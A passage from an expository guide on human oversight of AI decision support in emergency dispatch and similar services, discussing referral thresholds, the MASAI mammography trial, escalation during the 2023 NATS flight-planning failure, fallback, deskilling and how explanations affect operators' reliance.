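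Westbay still has to decide what to do with those 17. If they went ahead automatically, the system would be acting alone on cases it had flagged as risky, and roughly one a day would be wrong. It would be safer to mark them as unreviewed and return them to the dispatcher to decide by hand. At two extra minutes each, that would take about half an hour of staff time.

A decision about a stroke patient cannot wait even five minutes in a review queue. In the earlier example, going to the wrong hospital delayed the patient by 15 minutes, so a 22-minute wait for a reviewer would have done more harm than the error. Urgent cases need to go to the front of the queue, or bypass it and go straight to someone such as the hospital coordinator.

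Each review also causes more delay as the backlog grows. In the long-run model, the 200th referral of the day adds about eight minutes to everyone's combined waiting time, while the 300th adds about six hours. Saketos and colleagues account for this in their referral rule. Their system refers a case only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined burden of the review and the delay it will cause to later cases. The threshold therefore depends on the current backlog, and the system stops referring cases when the queue is full.

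Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with AI models that answered mathematics and medical questions. When reviewers could not keep up, it did much better than a rule that ignored the queue, but it made no difference when they finished each case before the next arrived. Saketos and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right, so their threshold would have to rise further for real dispatchers, who make mistakes. A rule of this kind also leads to the least checking on the busiest evenings. Westbay's supervisors should be able to see the current threshold, so that they can call in a third reviewer rather than let checking fall.

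### The MASAI trial

Much of the research on learning to defer uses stored data, but Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a referral rule in a working service. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The trial used an AI score to decide which mammograms needed two readers.

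*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.8% of cases, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They could see the score, and on examinations scored 8 or more they could also turn on marks that showed suspicious areas.

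Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. This was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years.

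| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. The trial also met its target for interval cancers, which the researchers had set in advance at no more than 20% above the rate with double reading. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the double-reading rate was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the upper end was just within the limit of 1.20.

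Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but that difference could easily be chance, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The figures for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, also need care. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might otherwise have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the sensitivity.

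MASAI is good evidence that a service can concentrate its second readers on a small share of cases without an obvious loss of safety. It cannot show how much of the result came from the referral rule, because the same software also marked suspicious areas and gave radiologists a risk rating. A radiologist also read every image, so the trial provides little evidence about systems that act alone on the cases they do not refer.

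### Errors the system is confident about

A rule that refers cases by their AI score will miss a case that the AI wrongly scores as low-risk. In MASAI's first 39,996 AI-supported examinations, radiologists found 244 cancers, 36 of them in images that scored 1 to 9. Six of those 36 were among the 30,464 images that scored 7 or below. Only one radiologist read each of these low-scoring images, so Lång and colleagues could not know how many more cancers a second radiologist would have found.

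In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 old examinations that two radiologists had already read independently. Transpara gave 110 of the 200 interval cancers a score of 1 to 9, so under MASAI's rule those examinations would have had only one reader. A second reader might not have helped, though, because the two original readings had together failed to find these cancers.

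The 737 cancers that the Norwegian radiologists did find are more worrying. The software scored 95 of them at 9 or below. A newer version raised 58 of the 95 to 10, and in 23 of those 58, only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything suspicious. If each radiologist had been equally likely to read alone, a single reading would have missed 11 or 12 of the 58. MASAI's lone readers had the AI's scores and marks, which may have partly made up for the lack of a second reader.

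Confident errors may be more common among unusual patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms of women with earlier breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. Of 18 cancers that screening had missed, the AI rated eight as low risk, nine as intermediate and one as elevated. A rule that referred only elevated scores would have sent one of the 18 to a second reader.

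Lowering the threshold is an inefficient way to reach these cases because it also brings in thousands of sound ones. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that when a model is limited in the rules it can learn, the best referral rule is not a cut-off on its own confidence. A separate detector is needed. At Westbay, that could be as simple as the check on the age of a hospital's status, which does not rely on the confidence of the model that chose the hospital.

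### Calibration and random sampling

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. When it gives recommendations a 3% chance of error, about 3 in 100 of them should be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If Westbay's software reports 1% when the true figure is 4%, it will decide cases itself that it should refer to a person.

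To check calibration, the system manager groups past recommendations by their stated chance of error and compares that chance with each group's actual error rate. But reviewers examine only the referred cases. Saketos and colleagues describe how a few lucky early results can make one level of confidence look safe, so the system stops referring cases at that level and reviewers never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm starts by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so it keeps referring cases until it has enough evidence. But they assume that accuracy stays constant. Once such a system stopped referring a kind of case, it could not detect drift, the decline in accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data.

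Random sampling of the unreferred cases fills this gap. Suppose the software refers 300 of Westbay's 1,000 daily recommendations and estimates an average error chance of 0.3% for the other 700. Each day someone picks 35 of the 700 at random and reviews them the next morning, when the outcomes are known and no ambulance is waiting. If the software is calibrated, reviewers should find about three errors in the 1,050 cases they check over 30 days.

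They find eight errors. Chance alone would produce eight or more less than 2% of the time, so the software is probably overconfident. The estimated error rate is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 1.5%. This is still below the 2.5% threshold, so on average these cases do not need a referral. But if five of the eight errors involve an out-of-date hospital status, cases with that problem probably do need one, and the system manager can write a trigger for them.

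The sample takes 105 minutes a day, but the two reviewers are 94% busy and have only 60 minutes to spare. Westbay would have to refer fewer cases or give the sampling to someone else. Managers under pressure will be tempted to drop the sampling, because on most days it finds nothing.

The system also has to be calibrated locally. Transpara's makers set its scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. In Norway 10.1% scored 10, but in the first MASAI analysis only 7.2% did, so the Swedish radiologists had less work than planned. At Westbay, an error of the same size in the other direction would mean 300 referrals a day instead of the planned 216, and the average wait would rise from under three minutes to 22.

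Every update needs a new check because a steady total can hide new errors, as it did after Westbay's overnight update. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, the number of interval cancers with a score of 10 only went from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had risen to that score and 24 had dropped below it.

Random sampling works poorly for rare faults. At Westbay, the mix-up between two hospitals with similar names occurs about once every 50 days. If the system never refers those cases, a 5% sample will include one about once every 1,000 days. Westbay is far more likely to hear about that fault from the vendor or a dispatcher.

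## Raising a problem to supervisors, engineers and the vendor

A dispatcher who notices a fault can reject the recommendation, but the next desk may receive the same mistake a minute later. To prevent that, the dispatcher has to escalate the problem, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise. Escalation differs from referral, which the software starts and which usually concerns one case, because a person starts it and it is often about the system itself.

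Suppose part of Westbay's vehicle-tracking feed freezes at 10:00. The map keeps showing some ambulances where they were then, so about one recommendation in 20 is for a crew that is much farther away than it appears. At Westbay's normal pace, that is one bad recommendation about every ten minutes. At 10:10, a crew shown as four minutes from a call radios that it is across the city.

### The time test

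Escalation can prevent harm only if:

detection + contact + diagnosis + action < time between the start of the fault and the harm

Repairing the feed would fail this test. If detection takes 10 minutes, reaching the right people 20, finding the cause 50 and fixing it 10, the system will have made about nine bad recommendations by 11:30. Suspending the function is much quicker because nobody has to find the cause. If the dispatcher needs two minutes to reach a supervisor, and the supervisor needs three to switch off vehicle recommendations, the bad recommendations stop at 10:15, after one or two. Dispatchers then radio crews to ask where they are. If that adds a minute per decision, each of the ten operators will do about 16 minutes of extra work before the repair.

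People should therefore make the operation safe before they try to understand the fault.

### An escalation ladder

| Who acts | Trigger | Time limit | Information to pass on | Authority gained at this step | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line operator | A recommendation conflicts with what a crew, caller or hospital reports, and the error could recur | Tells a supervisor within 2 minutes | The call, the recommendation and the conflicting report | Rejects the recommendation | Calls the supervisor's deputy, then the other organisation's supervisor |
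| Shift supervisor | One error that could cause serious harm, or two similar errors in an hour | Decides within 3 minutes whether to suspend | The affected function, when the errors began and whether it is suspended | Suspends the function for both organisations | The deputy decides |
| On-call engineer (system manager or deputy) | Any suspension, or a fault the supervisor cannot explain | Answers within 10 minutes and calls the vendor if the cause is still unknown 15 minutes later | Logs, software version, recent changes and repairs already tried | Restores the previous version or isolates a faulty feed | The supervisor calls the vendor directly |
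| Vendor | A call from the engineer or a supervisor | Puts a qualified engineer on the line within 15 minutes | The likely cause, other customers affected and a proposed repair | Changes the software at the system manager's written request | The function stays off and the system manager calls the vendor's duty director |
| Partner organisations | A suspension, or a fault that may affect their own work | Receive a first message within 10 minutes and updates every 30 minutes | What has stopped, what to expect and when the next update will come | Bring in staff or change their own plans | The supervisor calls a second named contact |

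The limits are invented, and each service would have to set its own with the time test. When a limit expires, the person makes the next call even if a repair seems close, and work on the repair continues. The partners are in the last row, but the supervisor contacts them at the same time as the engineer.

Partners need to be told early, partly because their own systems may be using the same bad data. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical power-grid operator whose vendor-supplied AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after an attacker has tampered with its sources. Other tools reuse the false information, and confusion over whether the vendor or the operator is responsible slows the response. A real failure in Britain shows how much time an organisation can lose between steps.

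### The NATS failure of 28 August 2023

NATS provides air traffic control for aircraft flying over the United Kingdom. Its flight-planning system converts airlines' plans into data for controllers. The system uses no AI and makes no recommendations, but investigators documented the escalation of a problem with it almost minute by minute.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan included a waypoint at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which shares the code DVL with one at Deauville, France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

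| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and staff begin entering flight data by hand |
| 09:06 | On-site engineers call a specialist, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in, since a full restart is impossible remotely |
| 10:43 | NATS tells Eurocontrol, which manages European traffic flow, that it needs flight restrictions |
| 11:00 | Restrictions take effect |
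| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own design expert |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS calls the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The supplier explains how to isolate the faulty message |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Controllers' computers always held the next four hours of flight data, and some staff thought this gave them nearly four hours to find a repair. But the data went out of date as flights changed their routes and times. NATS told the review panel that manual entry could keep up with the changes for only about two hours. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled around 800 in a busy hour.

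Restarting the software did not help, because a separate messaging system sent it the same flight plan every time the two reconnected. Staff had set up a queue to hold back new messages and believed nothing was getting through. According to NATS, this led them to rule out a single bad flight plan and look for more complex faults. Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and knew how they worked together, so it found a way round the problem in about 20 minutes.

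Service returned 1 hour 48 minutes after NATS called the supplier. At that pace, NATS would have had to call by 09:12, 40 minutes after the failure, to restore service before the restrictions began, and by 10:44 to restore it before the stored data ran out. These estimates may be optimistic, because Frequentis Comsoft said that the earlier work by NATS's engineers had helped it eliminate several causes. On the other hand, recovery included a 26-minute delay caused partly by a login problem unrelated to the diagnosis.

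NATS lost more time by taking the steps one after another than it did to the specialist's 95-minute journey. NATS calculated that without the journey, and with everything else unchanged, the supplier would have found the solution at 11:23, still after the restrictions began. At 10:58, while the specialist was still on the road, managers discussed calling the design expert, but nobody made the call for another 55 minutes.

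Staff had followed the escalation procedure, but it had few time limits. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, and there was no single official list of suppliers' contact details. During the incident calls, people suggested bringing in experts or the supplier, but the team stayed focused on the repair. Without a time limit, a busy engineer decides whether to call for help based on how close the answer seems.

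The restrictions protected safety, and the panel heard of no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

### What NATS changed

NATS immediately added filters to block similar flight plans and installed a permanent correction on the night of 18 September 2023. It also changed the login procedure, moved its conference calls with airlines to a better platform and updated its manual. Its investigation recommended setting clear criteria, such as elapsed time, for calling a supplier, keeping a single list of suppliers' emergency contacts, and reviewing whether one person should oversee an incident. NATS listed its work on all three as still under way.

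The Civil Aviation Authority's panel made 34 recommendations to NATS and others, including earlier warnings to airlines, regular joint rehearsals and specialist engineers on site when traffic is heavy. NATS estimated that keeping these engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this might not be justified all year but favoured more cover in summer. An earlier telephone call looks like the better first step, since having the specialist already on site would not have prevented the restrictions.

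In July 2024 the panel added that the original 2018 version of the software contained a check that would have sent the problem plan to staff and continued processing the others. The supplier's 2021 rewrite left it out. NATS had not known about the check, so it could not have noticed the removal. The aviation regulator said it would work with NATS to ensure the system could also keep running when it received other kinds of unexpected flight plan.

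### Calling too early or too late

Calling suppliers early also has drawbacks. NATS warned that contacting suppliers about every fault could make them slower to respond and leave its own engineers with less practice and confidence. Briefing a supplier also takes time that the engineers could spend on a simple repair.

Suppose an unnecessary call to the vendor wastes 20 minutes of staff time at Westbay. If the fault is real and vehicle recommendations are already suspended, every hour without a repair adds about 125 minutes of manual work. An early call is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in six chance of shortening the suspension by an hour. If nobody has suspended the function, the case for calling is stronger, because six more bad recommendations go out every hour.

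Warning partners involves a similar choice. Airlines and airports told the panel that they would rather be warned about a problem that NATS then solved quickly than learn late about a serious one. NATS feared that precautionary warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Both concerns are reasonable, and careful wording can address them. For example, "We have a fault and may restrict flights after 10:30" lets an airline prepare without cancelling anything.

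People may also hesitate to escalate a problem because doing so can seem like criticism of a colleague who is still working on it. A fixed time limit makes escalating easier because the caller can cite the limit without claiming that the colleague has failed. Supervisors should treat unnecessary calls, like unnecessary overrides, as a normal part of the work.

### Fallback and restart

Fallback is the planned way of working when the AI system is off or people do not trust it. The failsafe that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend depends on performance limits, which Westbay has to choose. One obvious measure is the number of overrides, which is normally about eight an hour. If overrides occur at random around that average, a limit of 16 an hour would cause a false alarm about once every three weeks, and a limit of 20 about once every two and a half years.

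Neither limit would reliably detect the frozen feed. Even if operators rejected every recommendation it affected, total rejections would rise only to about 14 an hour. Westbay therefore also needs direct checks on its data, such as an alarm when several moving ambulances stop reporting new positions. However, CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

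When performance crosses a limit, either supervisor can order fallback without asking a manager. The supervisor then sends all partners the same message, which names the suspended function and gives the time of the next update. On the day of the NATS failure, some regional airports learned about it from BBC News, and NATS held its first call with airlines more than three hours after the systems stopped. NATS also ended the calls before it lifted the restrictions, and airlines were still dealing with stranded passengers and crews days later. Westbay should continue its updates until the backlog has cleared.

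The fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces. NATS's backup had separate hardware and power but ran the same software as the main system. If Westbay's dispatchers switched off the recommendations but chose vehicles from the same frozen map, they would repeat the system's mistakes. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, including their own senses. A dispatcher can do this by asking the crew for its location.

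Manual work is also slower, so a fallback plan has to include ways to reduce the workload. NATS cut the permitted traffic from 360 flights an hour to 60 and then 30. It estimated that replacing 80% of the system's capacity by hand would require a roster of about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. An ambulance service cannot refuse emergencies, but Westbay could postpone routine transfers between hospitals.

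Before restarting a function, Westbay should meet four conditions:

- The engineer has found the cause or can keep it away from the system.
- The system gives sound answers on a set of test cases, including the ones that failed.
- Both supervisors agree to the restart.
- Operators and partners know when it will happen and what to watch for.

The first condition allows a restart before anyone fully understands the fault. NATS isolated the problem message before its engineers knew why it had stopped the software. They then processed test plans, checked the results and resumed automatic work. NATS began to ease the restrictions nearly an hour later.

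### Keeping the skill to work without AI

Fallback also depends on people who can still do the work without AI. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the video.

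Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopy performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills* (Becker's ASC) reports that the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres adopted it.

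The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network also reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI in a statistical model that included patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the whole decline. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautions that other factors may have influenced the findings. A study by Okumura and colleagues points the opposite way, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes it as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.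 Searching a video for growths is a different skill from choosing an ambulance, so Westbay cannot assume a loss of the same size, but it has enough reason to measure its own staff.

One option is for each operator to work without recommendations for two hours a month, at a quiet time. If each of about 25 decisions took two extra minutes, this would add 50 minutes per operator. The software could run in the background so that the system manager can compare its choices with the operator's and record how long the manual work takes. Those timings would also show how much work Westbay could handle during a real fallback.

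Practice alone may not preserve operators' skills. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. Operators should therefore see their results after each unaided session and get more training if their decisions become slower or worse. This is a sensible precaution, although the study did not test whether feedback or extra practice prevents this decline.

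Drills can cover faults that operators rarely meet on an ordinary shift. A trainer could freeze the vehicle positions in a simulation, time how long the dispatchers take to notice, and then follow the problem through each stage of escalation. Some drills should take place at night and include a real call to the vendor. NATS found that its on-call engineers and design experts had not taken part in the incident exercises it ran for operational staff. Its telephone conference system also could not handle the number of airlines and airports that joined, and the panel thought a realistic test should have revealed this weakness.

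## Explaining recommendations to the people who act on them

A practised dispatcher can choose a good hospital unaided if given a couple of minutes. But on an ordinary shift they have only seconds to judge the software's choice, so they depend on what the screen shows. An explanation is information that the software displays with a recommendation to help someone judge it. Explanations vary so much in what they reveal that a buyer learns little from hearing that a product is "explainable".

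### Five ways to explain one recommendation

At 14:05, Westbay's software recommends sending the man with a suspected stroke to the General, although the hospital's scanner broke down at 13:50. The vendor could explain this recommendation in at least five ways.

| What the explanation shows | What the dispatcher would see | Does it give a reason to check? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that mattered | Suspected stroke; nine minutes away; open to stroke patients | Only if the screen adds that the status dates from 13:45 |
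| Uncertainty | Chance of error: 1% | No, because nothing in the data counts against the General |
| The best alternative and why it lost | St Anne's: 16 minutes away, seven minutes longer | No, but it shows what changing the destination would cost |
| The limits the advice respects | Only hospitals that the status feed lists as open to stroke patients | A little, because the advice clearly depends on the feed |
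| Evidence for and against each option | The General: nearest, but status 20 minutes old. St Anne's: seven minutes longer, status also 20 minutes old | Yes, it suggests a call to the General |

The list of inputs describes the model correctly, but one item about the General is out of date, so the list helps only a dispatcher who can recognize the error. The 1% figure could do harm because it discourages a call that would have exposed the problem.

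Showing the alternative helps the dispatcher decide how to act on a doubt. Going straight to St Anne's takes seven minutes longer if the General can treat the patient and saves 15 minutes if it cannot, so it makes sense only if the chance that it cannot is above 7 in 22, or about 32%. A one-minute call before the crew leaves makes sense if that chance is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. Dispatchers will not work this out during an emergency, but one who sees "seven minutes longer" can judge that a vague doubt justifies a call but not a diversion.

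### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The last row of the table comes closest to "evaluative AI", which Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* as a replacement for recommendations in some kinds of work. He asks readers to imagine two friends. One always gives an answer and defends it, while the other asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred the first friend, but this poll did not test which friend leads to better decisions.

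Miller's main argument is that a recommendation fixes attention on one option, and the usual explanation then only justifies that option. It may include reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but not reasons one of them might be right. Experts tend to start with a hunch and look for evidence for and against it, so Miller wants software to help people find such evidence about whichever options they are considering.

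He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. This rules out most of a Westbay dispatcher's work, because a new recommendation arrives every 4.8 minutes. The approach would suit the senior dispatchers who spend three minutes on each referral, or a hospital coordinator deciding whether to move a patient on a ventilator.

Findings are mixed on whether evaluative AI, which gives people evidence instead of a recommendation, improves their decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a behavioural experiment that found no significant improvement. Participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think about the problem much as people do when they receive ordinary recommendations.

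### The cost of checking

Designers of explanations originally hoped that people who saw a bad reason would reject the bad advice that came with it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text and answering reading comprehension questions, using AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that these explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written them.

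Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think before they saw the AI's advice. Participants judged the nutritional content of meals from photographs, and some had to wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer first. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, so their overall performance did not significantly improve. The designs they performed best with were also the ones they liked least.

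If naming a hospital takes 15 seconds, asking Westbay staff for their own answer before showing them each of the day's 1,000 recommendations would take more than four hours of staff time a day. Doing this only for the few irreversible transfers would take very little time, and the software could then point out any disagreement between the staff member's answer and its recommendation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought the earlier explanations failed because they didn't save people effort. Reading an explanation of an answer to a reading comprehension question takes about as long as reading the passage. When both ways of checking are equally tiring, many people do neither and accept the suggestion. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance (accepting wrong advice) when it makes checking the advice much easier than redoing the task.

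Five experiments tested the idea with a total of 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

- **Harder task:** among 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest, 50 squares by 50, which were the hardest to solve alone.
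- **Harder explanation:** a written list of steps ("left, up, right") contained the same route but was harder to follow, and it worked no better than having no explanation.
- **Easier explanation:** when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.
- **Higher reward:** 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

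In the fifth experiment, 76 people placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results explain the earlier failures well, but the setting made errors easy to detect from an explanation. Every error appeared as a route through a wall, so a participant who followed the route could be certain that the answer was wrong. The General's broken scanner produces no such sign, because every item in the explanation would rest on the same false status and so be consistent with the others.

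The frozen vehicle feed is a better candidate. Asking a crew where it is takes about a minute, but reading "position last reported at 10:00" next to the crew's name takes perhaps two seconds. Over an operator's 100 daily recommendations, asking would take about 100 minutes and reading a little over three. Moving ambulances normally report new positions constantly, so an old one is easy to spot, like the blue line in the maze.

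The age of a hospital's status is less useful, because the status is often old even when nothing is wrong, so the dispatcher would still have to call to check. A faster status feed would help Westbay more than a better description of the current one.

### MAHALO

Experiments with mazes do not show how professionals respond to explanations in their own field. MAHALO, an EU-funded project that presented its results in 2022, tested air traffic controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them.

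Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts between aircraft by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn whenever two aircraft were getting too close. The researchers varied two things:

- **Conformance, or how closely the advice matched the controller's style.** It followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the group, or a solution that an algorithm had optimised without regard to either.
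- **Transparency, or how much the display revealed.** Controllers saw a line for the new heading, the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both of these plus a written reason that included the separation the software was aiming for.

Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic situations.

Transparency had no significant overall effect. Where there was a trend, controllers responded less favourably as the display revealed more. Conformance mattered, but not always in the same direction. In one of the Italian situations, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice in their own style, while in one of the Swedish situations they agreed more with advice in their own style or the group's.

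The distance between the aircraft explains part of this. The optimised advice aimed for about seven nautical miles in Italy and between ten and eleven in Sweden. Controllers who usually kept aircraft close to the optimised distance generally responded as well or better when the display showed more, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian situation with the fullest display, the median change to the planned separation was zero in the first group and 2.6 nautical miles in the second.

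These results may mean that the display worked, because it let controllers see a disagreement that the bare line had hidden. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, makes the general point that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice. A vendor's report that explanations made users accept more recommendations therefore does not show that the explanations work.

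MAHALO did not test whether controllers catch errors, because the three styles differed in preference and none was deliberately unsafe. The samples were small. The researchers also had too little data to train a personal model for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in that controller's earlier solutions.

Matching advice to a person's habits also has a drawback that acceptance ratings don't show. If a Westbay dispatcher habitually overlooked St Anne's, software that had learned the habit would overlook it too, and the dispatcher would not see the conflicting advice that might have prompted a second look. But unfamiliar advice takes more work to assess. CORDIS notes that a controller who receives it has to work out their own solution and then compare the two.

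### AI4REALNET

The AI4REALNET project (October 2023 to March 2027) is developing AI assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, which describes the project's approach, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) argue that simple explanations are often inadequate because they require blind trust. They think operators should be able to explore a recommendation, for example by asking what would happen if they chose something else.

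Mussi and colleagues describe a useful limit on the time available for exploration, called the "last time to decide". This is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a power line will overheat at 15:00 and rerouting the electricity takes 20 minutes, the operator must decide by 14:40. An operator who needs five minutes to compare the options must have them by 14:35. An explanation therefore helps only if the operator can use it in the time remaining.

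TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, already uses GridOptions, a tool associated with the project, in its control room to plan for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. The tool shows several plans side by side with evidence for and against each, and operators can view the details, down to the individual switches. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it.

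No operator failed any of the 11 small tasks, and four needed no help. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated it easy to use, with minimal workload. They sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switches because they already knew which ones were involved. This is sensible for experts, but it means they would not see an error in the drawing.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no cases of poor AI advice. The test shows that experienced operators can work through the evidence for and against several plans, but not that they would notice a bad plan.

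Later work may fill this gap. By September 2025 the project had developed "what-if" displays and a test plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), by the project's coordinator, describes software for grid operators that includes an explainability dashboard and a way to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. As of February 2026, the partners planned to combine the parts in April at RTE, the French grid operator. A failure warning could let operators check the agent with less effort than any account of its reasoning would, provided that the warning does not depend on the same faulty data as the agent.

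### Who needs what

An explanation that suits one job can get in the way of another.

| Person | Time available | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | A few seconds | The one fact most likely to overturn the advice, and the next best option | "Position last reported at 10:00. Next best crew: two minutes longer" |
| Senior dispatcher reviewing a referral | About three minutes | Evidence for and against each serious option, with sources and times | A comparison of the General and St Anne's |
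| Supervisor | A few minutes each hour | Patterns across many recommendations | "Six of the last nine rejected destinations had a status over 20 minutes old" |
| Investigator | Days | A record from which the software can reproduce the recommendation | The inputs, model version, settings and screen as they were at 14:05 |

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies this division to an experimental AI agent. Instructors and controllers can replay each conflict step by step and see which strategy the agent chose. The designers intend the replays for training and later review, because so much detail would burden a controller during routine work.

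Front-line operators also need to know, before the shift begins, where the system tends to fail. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They asked to know the system's strengths and weaknesses so they could decide where to focus. Exam marking is not a live operation, but a dispatcher who knows that the new model mishandles burns cases can also focus their checks on those.

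An investigator's record has to include the explanation exactly as the dispatcher saw it. An explanation the software writes after an accident may mention how old the hospital's status information was, even if the original didn't.

### What the vendor supplies

The vendor controls the software that produces the explanation, so the contract should require it to supply:

- the source and time of every input that appears in an explanation
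- the options that the software discarded, and the rule or score that excluded them
- a statement of whether the explanation comes from the calculation that chose the recommendation or from a separate program that describes it afterwards
- a list of the kinds of error that the explanation cannot reveal
- a stored copy of each explanation, with the model version and settings
- a test version into which the operating organisation can insert wrong recommendations.

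The third item matters most when a language model writes the explanation. Suppose Westbay's vendor adds a model that receives the chosen destination and writes, "The General is the nearest hospital able to treat this patient." That sentence would read just as well if the ranking had gone wrong for an unrelated reason.

Only the operating organisation can find out whether explanations help its staff. The vendor can test in a quiet room whether people understand a display, but it can't test whether a Westbay dispatcher will use the display with a caller on the line.

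### Persuasion without information

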